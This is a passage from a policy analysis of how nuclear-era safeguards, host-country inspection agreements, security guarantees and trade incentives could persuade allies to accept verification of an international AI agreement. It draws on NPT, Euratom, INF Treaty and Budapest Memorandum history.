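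Foster replied that two men had needed only two days to inspect the Yankee reactor in the United States. He added that a host country had a say in which nationalities were on an inspection team. His deputy, Fisher, discussed a firmer promise in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Under it, the United States would give allies a written interpretation of the rules and support them if anyone at the IAEA challenged their rejection of Soviet inspectors.

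The allies got most of what they wanted on this point. The treaty's preamble endorses the use of instruments to check the flow of material at "certain strategic points". A model agreement that IAEA members negotiated in 1970 and 1971 limits routine inspections to such points, requires the agency to protect commercial secrets, and lets a state reject individual inspectors.

### Letting Euratom share the inspecting

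West Germany and Italy already had international inspectors because they belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, along with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom owned the fissionable material that its members used for peaceful purposes, and its staff checked what happened to it. The West German government thought a second set of inspectors would be discriminatory. The Italians feared that France, which would not sign the treaty, would attract nuclear investment by offering companies a place free of IAEA checks.

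The simplest solution for the Europeans was for the IAEA to accept Euratom's findings, but Moscow called this "self-inspection". In November 1967 West Germany sent Washington a paper that Fisher read as barring IAEA inspectors from the Euratom countries entirely. A later volume of the history from the U.S. State Department (2018) records that he thought the United States could not defend that position, which would require it to tell the world that arms control had stalled because the West refused inspection.

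By December the talks were stuck, and two senior State Department officials suggested replacing compulsory safeguards with a statement that safeguards were desirable. One of them argued that inspections would provide only "marginal additional assurance", because they covered declared plants and would miss secret ones. The arms control agency replied that without inspections Egypt would keep suspecting Israel. It also thought that dropping inspections would not satisfy the allies, whose main objections were to the ban on weapons and its indefinite length.

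The agency won the argument, but the episode shows a danger of needing particular partners. If the Netherlands or South Korea held out against an AI agreement, negotiators might be tempted to weaken the checks to get its signature.

Allies signed the treaty first and settled the details of inspection later. The treaty lets states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", and does not mention Euratom. Foster described the aim as something between "complete duplication" and "a mere paper check". Under the agreement that Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA signed in April 1973, Euratom's inspectors continue their work and the IAEA verifies their findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Japan wanted treatment as good as Euratom's before it ratified, and obtained a similar role for its national inspectors.

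In the joining condition set out earlier, these concessions mainly lowered *C*, the cost of the obligations. The allies were still subject to outside checks, from which the German paper would have exempted them.

### Johnson's offer to open American plants

The commercial complaint was harder to answer, because the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections and nobody could make France join. The United States could at least put its own companies under the same rules. Foster's agency suggested this in February 1967, and leading members of Congress liked the idea. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". He said he was not asking others to accept safeguards "that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Britain made a similar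 offer two days later.

The offer covered private companies. In *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (1978), President Jimmy Carter quotes Johnson as saying that it included the fuel in reactors owned by utilities and the plants that made and reprocessed that fuel. Carter told the Senate that the offer was meant to show that safeguards would put no country at a commercial disadvantage.

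Brandt welcomed the offer as important progress towards equal and mutual controls, according to the U.S. State Department history. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger wrote Johnson a cordial letter, and later indicated that it replaced the paper to which Fisher had objected. But the offer did not end the dispute. At a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany still asked for four political assurances, and Italy would not support any of the three drafts under discussion. Japan welcomed the offer but still wanted the IAEA to review its whole safeguards system when the treaty came into effect.

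The IAEA has inspected very little in the nuclear-armed states. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, explains that inspections cost money and that the agency usually learns almost nothing from checking one more civil plant in a country that already has the bomb. An American laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all nuclear material in the five official nuclear powers and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 required for the agency's existing work.

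Johnson's offer therefore advanced equal treatment more in principle than in practice. A partner that wanted American AI companies to bear the same burden as its own companies would need a right to inspect them, an agreed minimum number of inspections, and a budget to pay for those inspections.

Article IV of the treaty was the other commercial concession. It recognises every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Italy wanted a specific assurance that it could get nuclear fuel. Foster answered that the general promise to cooperate already covered this, so Italy received no guaranteed quantity or price. Washington later tightened its terms of supply.

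### Rank, protection and a time limit

Italy's ambassador told Rusk in February 1967 that the treaty could leave Italy permanently inferior, especially if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Foreign minister Amintore Fanfani worried that a later generation would say the government had sold the country out. Italy and West Germany had some compensation in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, created in December 1966, where they held permanent seats and could discuss how the alliance would use American nuclear weapons. American officials assured the Germans that the treaty would not interfere with the group's work.

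Washington gave up less by offering seats in the planning group than it would have under an earlier plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed NATO crews, jointly owned by the allies. Moscow had insisted that the treaty rule out such a fleet. Membership of the group gave West Germany information and influence, but no weapons. It offered nothing to Japan, which was outside NATO. But Foster told the Japanese ambassador that "all bets would be off" if a nuclear power launched or supported an attack that made the use of nuclear weapons imminent. He thought the treaty would not bind a country defending itself against such an attack.

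The allies also wanted a time limit. In February 1967 Italy asked for a right to leave after five years if disarmament had made no progress. Rusk replied that this would produce "eight-month pregnancies", because countries would prepare to build weapons just before the date arrived. Italy then suggested 15 years, and later its president spoke of 20. Soviet delegates thought anything under 25 years was not worth considering.

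The final treaty requires a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. This gave Italy less than it had asked for, since a single country could not end its obligations simply by waiting. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. A member can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes American officials' warnings in 1968 that a country could legally come close to having a bomb and then withdraw. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a member could collect chips under inspection and then leave with them.

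West Germany worried that American protection might end before its own obligations did, because any member could leave NATO from 1969, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty would last at least 25 years. In February 1968 a German official asked for a "solemn declaration" by the president that American nuclear and conventional forces would stay ready to defend Europe. Washington offered only to reaffirm its existing NATO commitments, and added that a fundamental change in the guarantee would justify leaving the treaty. Bonn was not satisfied, but the response gave it grounds to leave if American protection ended. A partner that accepts AI inspections in exchange for defence could ask for a similar clause.

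The United States had no alliance with India to reaffirm. It drafted a declaration promising to seek help through the Security Council for any non-nuclear country attacked with nuclear weapons, but told its diplomats that the declaration created no new commitments. An Indian diplomat said privately that no such assurance had any real meaning, and India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The three allies took years to commit themselves.

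| Country | Signed the treaty | Ratified | Agreement on IAEA inspections took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 21 February 1977 |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 21 February 1977 |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | 2 December 1977 |
| United States (voluntary) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 9 December 1980 |

West Germany and Italy did not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to inspect them. Waiting protected them against unacceptable inspection terms but not against a broken American promise, because their inspection agreement took effect almost four years before the one that carried out Johnson's offer.

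### Whether inducements or threats persuaded West Germany

The concessions may be only part of the explanation. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969 and argues that a powerful ally may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. In his account, a state in a dangerous position can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it has a reason to want both the guarantee and its own bomb. The protector therefore has to make the guarantee conditional on giving up the bomb and promise to keep protecting an ally that complies. The threat works best against an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

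West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever given. That commitment included hundreds of thousands of American troops, a formal treaty, nuclear weapons on German soil and physical access to those weapons for German soldiers (Miller 2016, *Article Review 50*). Such interest was not unusual, since 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The official history also hints at a threat, recording that in January 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador that the Germans understood that going nuclear would break up NATO.

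Miller finds the argument convincing but sees two gaps. Gerzhoy does not establish how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. Troops and consultation should have been enough, yet West Germany showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force. It is also unclear why an ally would start seeking nuclear weapons if it could foresee the threat. As a possible explanation, Miller suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

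Gerzhoy's account is also limited as a guide to AI verification, because it explains why West Germany gave up the bomb, not why it let inspectors into its power stations and laboratories. On inspections, the Americans mostly bargained. They rewrote drafts, opened their own plants to inspection and even considered making safeguards optional. Foster did apply some pressure, since he expected that neither Germany nor Italy would want to be blamed for killing the treaty, but this was much milder than threatening to leave an ally undefended.

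German politics probably mattered too. In April 1968 the American ambassador saw no clear majority in parliament for or against the treaty. Kiesinger's party was split and Brandt's was in favour. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and West Germany signed within six weeks. He also wanted better relations with Moscow, which had made West Germany joining the treaty part of its talks with Bonn on renouncing force. The concessions on inspection may only have made it easier for an already willing government to sign.

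If threats are necessary, they would work better on some AI partners than others. Japan and South Korea depend on American forces much as West Germany did, but India does not, and the United Arab Emirates could look for other suppliers of arms and technology. A threat could also make an ally doubt that American protection would last, which in Gerzhoy's account is why allies want an alternative. Washington would therefore need to show that the guarantee would hold once the ally had complied. Statistical studies of guarantees also have to account for this mix of threat and reassurance.

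### Soviet inspectors at bases in Western Europe

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could send inspectors to the other's bases. But many of the American bases were in Western Europe, and the United States could not give Soviet officials the right to enter Belgium or Italy.

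The host countries were not parties to the main treaty, so the United States made a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany in Brussels on 11 December. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), it took effect on 1 June 1988. The Dutch base had not yet received any missiles, but the Netherlands counted as a host because the definition in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* includes countries that had only the supporting structures.

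Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, the United States remained fully responsible to Moscow for carrying out the treaty at its bases, while the host countries promised to help and took on no obligations beyond those in the agreement. The hosts had to approve an inspection flight within 90 minutes of hearing that the Soviets had filed a flight plan, and they might learn which base the inspectors wanted to see only an hour before the team left the airport. The team had to reach the base within nine hours of naming it. The visit could last 24 hours and be extended by up to eight.

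Within those limits, the hosts had considerable control.

| Stage | What the host government could do |
|---|---|
| Before a visit | Object within 15 days to a proposed inspector who had a criminal record or whom it or the United States had expelled |
| Arrival | Examine the inspectors' equipment jointly with the Americans, and impound anything unrelated to the inspection |
| Journey | Choose the route from the airport to the base |
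| Inspection | Nominate one or more of the official escorts |
| Afterwards | Ask the Americans for a briefing, and have an inspector who broke the rules struck off the list |
| Changes to the treaty | Block any amendment to the inspection rules that directly affected its rights, interests or obligations |

The agreement controlled which inspectors came, what they carried and which roads they saw, but it did not allow a host to refuse an inspection because the timing was inconvenient or the base was sensitive. Such a right would have made surprise visits useless. The United States also paid for meals, lodging and services that it asked the hosts to provide. The arrangement ended after thirteen years.

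The hosts' main reward was the removal of Soviet missiles that could reach them. The encyclopaedia article *INF Treaty* gives a total of 1,846 Soviet missile systems destroyed, compared with 846 American ones. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, the last of which was eliminated in May 1991. The United States also removed missiles that had provoked large protests in Western Europe. The hosts gained a limited voice in that they could protect their own interests during inspections, but Washington and Moscow negotiated the treaty and judged each other's compliance.

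Some Europeans thought the INF Treaty made them less safe. A Cato Institute analysis from the time described West German fears of being abandoned by the United States, and a wider worry among security experts that removing the missiles would separate America from Europe's defence. The agreement that brought inspectors into the host countries also removed part of their protection. The hosts' benefits also depended on a treaty that others could end, and in February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

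The same page describes an adjustment made after the Soviet Union broke up, when six of the new states had sites that were open to inspection. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had only one site each, stayed in the treaty but, with the other parties' agreement, did not attend its commission or take part in inspections. An AI agreement could offer a similarly limited role to a country with a single large data centre.

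### What carries over to data centres

An agreement between the United States and China to check each other's chips would face the same difficulty as the missile treaty, because companies from both countries also use chips in other countries. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a workable system would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. A basing-country agreement is a good model for including these states. Under such an agreement, Norway, for example, could control inspectors' visas, routes and equipment, and could block changes to the rules, while the United States would answer to China for what American companies did there.

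The missile bases were in one respect easier to open, because the American government ran them and could order its officers to cooperate. A data centre in Norway might belong to one company and serve customers from several countries. Daley suggests that national law would have to require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. Johnson's offer is a precedent for including private firms, although a utility's reactor held fewer secrets than an AI developer's training runs do.

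Inspectors at a missile base mainly had to count and identify objects that both sides were about to destroy. IAEA inspectors can check whether plutonium is missing without learning everything about the plant. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement may need records of the computation itself, which could show how a developer trains its models. Daley warns that each additional check can expose valuable information, and that better AI makes the problem worse. Inspectors can use the same analysis to find a hidden training run and to work out a company's methods from its records.

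Some of the old protections would still help. Counting chips and measuring electricity at agreed points would be the nearest equivalent to tracking nuclear material. The Euratom arrangement suggests that a European or Japanese institute could do the routine inspections, with an international body checking its findings and taking some of its own measurements. This would keep most secrets among people the host already trusted. It would go further than the 2023 proposal to certify national regulators, because outsiders would see some of the evidence directly.

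Examining the inspectors' equipment would be much harder in AI verification. Belgian officials could establish what a camera or measuring tape was for, but a device attached to a computing cluster might run for years, and a malicious function could be hidden in its chips or software. Partners would probably want to help design such devices, or choose samples at random and take them apart.

The biggest difference is in what partners would gain. The missile hosts were within range of the other side's missiles, so they benefited directly when both sides' weapons were eliminated. Norway could admit Chinese inspectors to all its data centres and still face the same danger from models trained in California or Hangzhou. Findings from its own sites would be of little use to it. Such a host would have good reason to ask for limits on the leading developers and for access to what inspectors found in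 the United States and China.

Most AI partners also have less to bargain with than West Germany did. West Germany could plausibly have built a bomb, so both superpowers valued its promise not to, but few AI partners could build a frontier model alone. Those that make essential equipment have more influence, but some proposals would also require more of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required West Germany to give up a weapon it did not have, and Article IV let it keep its nuclear industry. Limits on chip production or on exports of chip-making machines would cut into existing industries in the Netherlands and South Korea.

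## Whether security guarantees make states accept limits

A country that gave up part of an industry, or the hope of building its own frontier model, might want protection in return. Amodei's coalition depends most on that trade, since its members would use AI to defend one another. In Belfield's joint project, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably accept American decisions partly because they need American forces. The designers of the agreement against superintelligence think relying on a superpower is unwise, and a universal body could offer only the protection its members volunteered.

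Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons and applies imperfectly to AI. This evidence, including Gerzhoy's study of West Germany, mainly concerns whether protected states try to build a bomb, not whether they let inspectors in. A guarantee is also a better substitute for a bomb than for an AI model. An ally under the American nuclear umbrella already has much of the protection its own bomb would give it, but it would still want AI for its factories and hospitals.

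### What the statistical studies found

About thirty states have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half of them were American allies or partners. By the 1970s the group included five of fourteen NATO allies, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. These figures don't show that guarantees are useless, because they leave out what the same allies would have done without protection.

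Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tried to estimate that difference by comparing many cases statistically and then studying South Korea in detail. They found that guarantees reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. The result is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce it, but the effect could still be small. Gartzke and Kroenig, in their introduction to the journal issue, count the article as support for what policymakers already believed.

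Different kinds of security guarantee may have different effects. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, tested alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons separately. He found strong evidence that hosting foreign nuclear weapons reduces a state's motive to build its own, only very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. In his theory, a commitment helps by making a threatened state less afraid that its protector will abandon it. But the state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons if it fears they will draw it into another state's war.

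The terms of an alliance seem to matter too. Narang, in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, reports that allies are less likely to pursue a bomb when their alliance with a nuclear power has precise terms and strong joint military institutions. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state decides it needs the bomb only if it is very powerful, or if it is weak and lacks an ironclad guarantee. If these findings are right, a vague promise to defend a partner would do little to win its consent to AI inspections.

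All these results are less reliable than they look. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered important. He checked whether each result held when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether a model fitted to some cases could predict others. Few of the variables explained the existing pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions.

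Few countries have built a nuclear weapon, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusions, according to CSIS, an American think tank. Researchers usually record whether a state did nothing, explored the option, pursued a weapon or acquired one, but they disagree about where exploring ends and pursuing begins. Some lists include Indonesia because of what its leaders said, but leave out Japan, Italy and West Germany, which worked on technology that could have produced material for a bomb.

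Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely accept Bell's criticism. They add that a weak correlation does not prove a factor has no effect, since the factor may be badly measured. They also point out that Bell's 31 variables leave out whether a country's rulers want to open its economy to the world. Since the 1970s, decisions to give up nuclear weapons have been closely associated with decisions to open the economy. This would suggest that market access can produce some of the effect that people credit to protection.

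### Why protected and unprotected states are hard to compare

The United States does not assign security guarantees at random. It may protect the states in most danger, which are also the most tempted to build nuclear weapons, or it may prefer reliable friends that would have forgone them anyway. Either pattern distorts a comparison between states with and without guarantees.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten threatened states each have a 40 per cent chance of seeking nuclear weapons, ten safe states each have a 10 per cent chance, and a guarantee always halves a state's chance.

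| Who receives guarantees | Protected states that seek a bomb | Unprotected states that seek a bomb | What the guarantee appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatened states | 20% | 10% | Doubles the risk |
| The safe states | 5% | 40% | Cuts the risk by seven-eighths |
| Half of each group, at random | 12.5% | 25% | Halves the risk, which is correct |

Statisticians can adjust for how threatened a state is, but only if they can measure the threat as its government saw it.

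The problem may be less serious for Reiter's strongest result. More than twenty states have hosted foreign nuclear weapons since 1945. The nuclear powers seem to have sent them mainly to protect allies and project military power, with little thought of preventing proliferation. If the weapons went to the allies in most danger, as in the first row, the comparison would understate their effect.

A survey can avoid some of this difficulty by asking the same people about different situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy experts and officials from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon from 1 to 5.

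| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| At present | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The United States threatens to abandon it unless it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States abandons it or withdraws its troops unconditionally | 2.35 |

American abandonment raised support for nuclear weapons by 24 per cent, but average support stayed well below the scale's midpoint of 3. A conditional threat to withdraw had a smaller effect than an unconditional withdrawal. Most respondents also named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. The respondents were a small group answering questions about hypothetical events, and people might react more strongly to a real withdrawal.

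### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

Baillie (2018), in *When Can a Nuclear Security Guarantee Prevent Allied Proliferation?*, traces South Korea's doubts about the American security guarantee to July 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies should supply more of the manpower for their own defence. Nixon began large troop withdrawals in 1971 and visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972. President Park Chung Hee feared that Washington would sacrifice South Korea for better relations with its enemies, and started a secret weapons programme called Project 890.

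The United States discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in late 1974. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided to block the country's access to sensitive technology, watch its nuclear sites more closely and press it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. President Gerald Ford had already promised President Park Chung-hee that American troops would stay. In June 1975, Park told journalists that South Korea would build nuclear weapons if it lost the protection of the American nuclear umbrella.

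The United States promised to stay in South Korea but also threatened to leave over its nuclear weapons programme. In 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship if the programme continued. American officials also threatened to hold up financing for a nuclear power station. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium and suspended the weapons work, though Baillie reports that it kept looking for components abroad.

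Such a threat works only if the ally believes that complying will spare it, a point that *Security Assurances* (Knopf 2010) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. President Jimmy Carter weakened that belief in 1977 by planning to withdraw American ground troops even though Park had complied. Some observers suspect that the plan prompted new weapons work, and South Korean scientists were still breaking safeguards rules in the early 1980s. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

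Baillie concludes that South Korea pushed ahead when American resolve and shared interests both looked weak, and paused when one of them recovered. The sequence of events fits this conclusion well. But the loan for the power station could also explain the pause, and Park had been building an export economy since 1964, so he had much to lose from a break with Washington. The case is also hard to reconcile with Reiter's finding about troops. One explanation is that allies get used to a steady number of soldiers and react mainly to sudden cuts, which a comparison of troop levels could miss.

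Taiwan began work towards a nuclear weapon in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. The United States then moved closer to Beijing and reduced its forces on the island. In 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not extract plutonium from used fuel. When American experts found suspicious work the next year, Washington demanded that Taiwan stop it and temporarily shut down its research reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for fuel for its power stations.

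The United States then ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, effective January 1980. It continued to sell Taiwan arms but no longer promised to fight for it. Taiwan resumed some weapons work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) treats South Korea, Taiwan and Japan as exceptions to a generally good record, because all three took steps towards a nuclear weapon despite an American guarantee. Washington stopped South Korea and Taiwan partly by threatening to withhold fuel or loans that they could not easily replace. Unlike the threat of abandonment that Gerzhoy describes, this kind of threat doesn't make an ally doubt its protection, and a threat to withhold chips could work the same way in an AI agreement.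 South Korea and Taiwan both resumed forbidden work after promising to stop, so an AI agreement could not exempt allies from inspection just because they had accepted protection.

### Promises that fall short of a guarantee

Most states have no defence treaty with a nuclear power and have received only weaker assurances. According to Knopf, countries that gave up nuclear weapons asked the nuclear powers for both positive and negative assurances against nuclear attack. In 2010 he knew of only one earlier study that had tried to measure whether these assurances worked, and he thought they might be the least studied way that states influence one another.

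On 19 June 1968, shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 255, with India abstaining. The resolution states that the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. It also welcomes the stated intention of some of those members to help the victim. But it does not specify what help they would give, and any permanent member could veto action, even if it had made the attack itself.

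Resolution 984, of April 1995, goes somewhat further. It takes note of negative assurances by all five recognised nuclear powers and mentions medical, technical and humanitarian help for a victim. China promised never to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. A month later the treaty's members agreed to extend it indefinitely. Many of them had wanted a binding treaty on assurances and never got it, so they accepted a permanent obligation in return for promises that the nuclear powers could revise. The nuclear powers were also making other concessions at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the resolution helped.

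The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more practical assurance. Under Article X, a member can ask for help if it believes someone has used or is threatening to use chemical weapons against it. The help can include detectors, protective clothing, decontamination equipment, antidotes and advice. Each member must contribute to a fund, agree to supply aid on request, or declare in advance what it could provide.

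The article also requires the head of the convention's inspectorate to open an investigation within 24 hours of a request and report within 72 hours, with extensions if necessary. The executive council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide, by simple majority and with no country holding a veto, whether to send more help. If there are clear victims, the head of the inspectorate can send emergency aid without waiting for the council.

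Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention promises members help against chemical weapons but does not oblige anyone to fight for a victim, which makes the promise easier to keep. Nearly every state has joined the convention, but they had other reasons to join, including trade and widespread revulsion at the weapons. The article may have mattered most to countries that could not afford their own protective equipment. The same countries would probably value a similar promise about AI.

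### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine received the best-known security assurance. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow still controlled their launch. Ukraine's parliament made security guarantees a condition of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest, and Ukraine joined the treaty the same day. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

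The three powers reaffirmed a commitment "to respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also reaffirmed their obligation "to refrain from the threat or use of force" against it and promised not to coerce it economically. Their promise to help Ukraine was much narrower. They would "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" if it suffered or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". The signatories would also consult if questions arose about these commitments.

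American officials insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" could have implied a duty to fight, as in NATO. The Ukrainian text uses the word for guarantees, so Ukrainians could easily believe their country had received more than Washington and London meant to give.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, and the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister was also in Paris but did not take part. The day before, President Vladimir Putin had argued that if Ukraine had gone through a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia, which the memorandum did not require.

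On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. The United States and Britain supplied large amounts of weapons and money but did not send troops to fight. Russia had broken its negative assurances, while the United States and Britain had kept theirs. Their promise to seek help through the Council did not apply because Russia had not used nuclear weapons.

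The Budapest Memorandum got Ukraine to accept limits, but the experience has made Ukraine much less willing to accept a similar promise. In December 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the document a monument to short-sightedness and ruled out any substitute for full NATO membership.

It is less clear how far the memorandum's failure damaged trust elsewhere. Kim and Huffmon (2025) report that well over 60 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. One of the surveys they rely on is from December 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion can't have created that majority. South Korea also has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops, while Ukraine had neither protection.

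Partners in an AI agreement could still learn from the text's weaknesses. It let the likeliest attacker block the promised help, and it set no deadline for consultations and no consequence for failing to attend them.

### How far allies trust American protection now

Doubts about American protection have grown among US treaty allies. *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts 2025) attributes the renewed interest in sharing control of nuclear weapons to greater threats combined with reduced American reliability. Dalton (2026) wrote in March 2026 that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons were under the American nuclear umbrella. He sees at least some public debate about seeking them in countries including Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. For several decades earlier, Washington had worried mainly about hostile states such as North Korea and Iran.

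Publicly debating nuclear weapons is a much smaller step than starting a programme to build them. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* says that a 2023 declaration by Washington and Seoul tempered the debate in South Korea, though it remains active there and in Japan. South Korean support for acquiring nuclear weapons has also stayed high while South Koreans continued to believe in the American guarantee. Polls about nuclear weapons are therefore a poor measure of trust in the guarantee, since people may want the weapons for other reasons, such as status or independence.

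More protection does not always bring more restraint. In a British survey experiment, a credible American guarantee increased support for investing in the country's own nuclear forces because people feared the United States would pull them into a war. An AI coalition that promised mutual defence against China could cause similar worries in South Korea or the Emirates, which have ties with Beijing.

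In the joining condition, distrust lowers *q*, the probability that the promise holds. It also makes the obligations feel heavier, because a government that expects to face a crisis alone will be more reluctant to give up its own AI or reveal where its military chips are. Allies that doubt the existing treaties have little reason to believe a bigger promise of defence from Washington, so smaller promises that they can check would probably work better.

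### What an AI security assurance could cover

Help against cyberattacks is the most obvious security guarantee an agreement could offer, alongside several other benefits. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds that advances in AI models are making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, and concludes from earlier crises that these states are stronger together.

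| Assurance | Who could give it | How a partner could tell whether it was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cyber defence | The United States, or a group of middle powers | Response times in exercises and real attacks |
| Early access to defensive models | A developer, with its government's permission | The date its own defenders could start using each model |
| Warning of AI incidents | States with frontier developers, or an inspectorate | Comparison of warnings with inspection findings and later disclosures |
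| Help against retaliation for joining | Large markets such as the European Union, the United States and Japan | Money in a fund before any dispute starts |
| No attack or coercion using AI | The United States and China above all | Easily for trade measures, poorly for secret cyberattacks |

Early access matters because a model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever has it first. If Japanese banks received such a model a month before its general release, they could repair their systems before criminals could use the model. A promise of online access would be easy to break, as the withdrawal of foreign access to Claude Mythos showed. A copy running in a guarded Japanese data centre, as in Belfield's joint project, comes closest to the stationed weapons in Reiter's study, though the developer would probably want to inspect the site.

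The channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026 could become a source of warnings. At present, a partner would hear about an incident only if one of the two chose to tell it. An agreement could require both to inform every member within, for example, 24 hours of an alert. Partners would find it hard to tell when a warning had not been sent, but inspectors with access to developers' incident records could compare them with the warnings members had received.

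A country that hosts inspectors or joins one side's export controls can realistically worry about retaliation. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China restricted group tourism and closed many shops belonging to the Korean company that had supplied the land. South Korea's alliance with the United States protected it against invasion but not against lost sales. Members of an AI agreement could promise to buy more from a country facing retaliation or to compensate its companies. A fund with money already in it would be more convincing than a promise to consult.

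Negative assurances would be the hardest to check. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can both strengthen and undermine cyber defence, and that a state might not know that an adversary had already compromised its systems in a secret attack. A partner could not rely on a promise it could not monitor, so it might do better to ask for limits on the information inspectors may pass to intelligence services, such as the locations of its military chips.

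Article X offers a usable template for the cyber part. Members could declare in advance which experts, computing time and defensive AI models they would lend. A victim would send its request to a technical body, which would review the evidence within a fixed number of hours and could release emergency help on its own authority. The body would not need to establish who was responsible before it helped, because identifying the source of a cyberattack is often slow and disputed. Middle powers could set this up without the United States, though it would be weaker without the best American models.

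Japan can learn whether the United States would fight for it only in a war, but it would find out within months whether defensive models and warnings were arriving on time. It could make concessions in stages, for example by opening one data centre to inspectors in the first year and more as the promised help arrived.

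## Whether trade conditions bring states into inspection regimes

Market access is easier to check than a promise of protection. A Korean company, for example, learns within days whether another country has let its product in. Countries can also withhold access as a penalty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade with non-parties, and the regimes on money laundering and aviation safety make it harder for countries with weak oversight to do business abroad. States changed their behaviour under all four, but it is often hard to tell how much of the change was due to trade.

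### Why a penalty on outsiders can make states join

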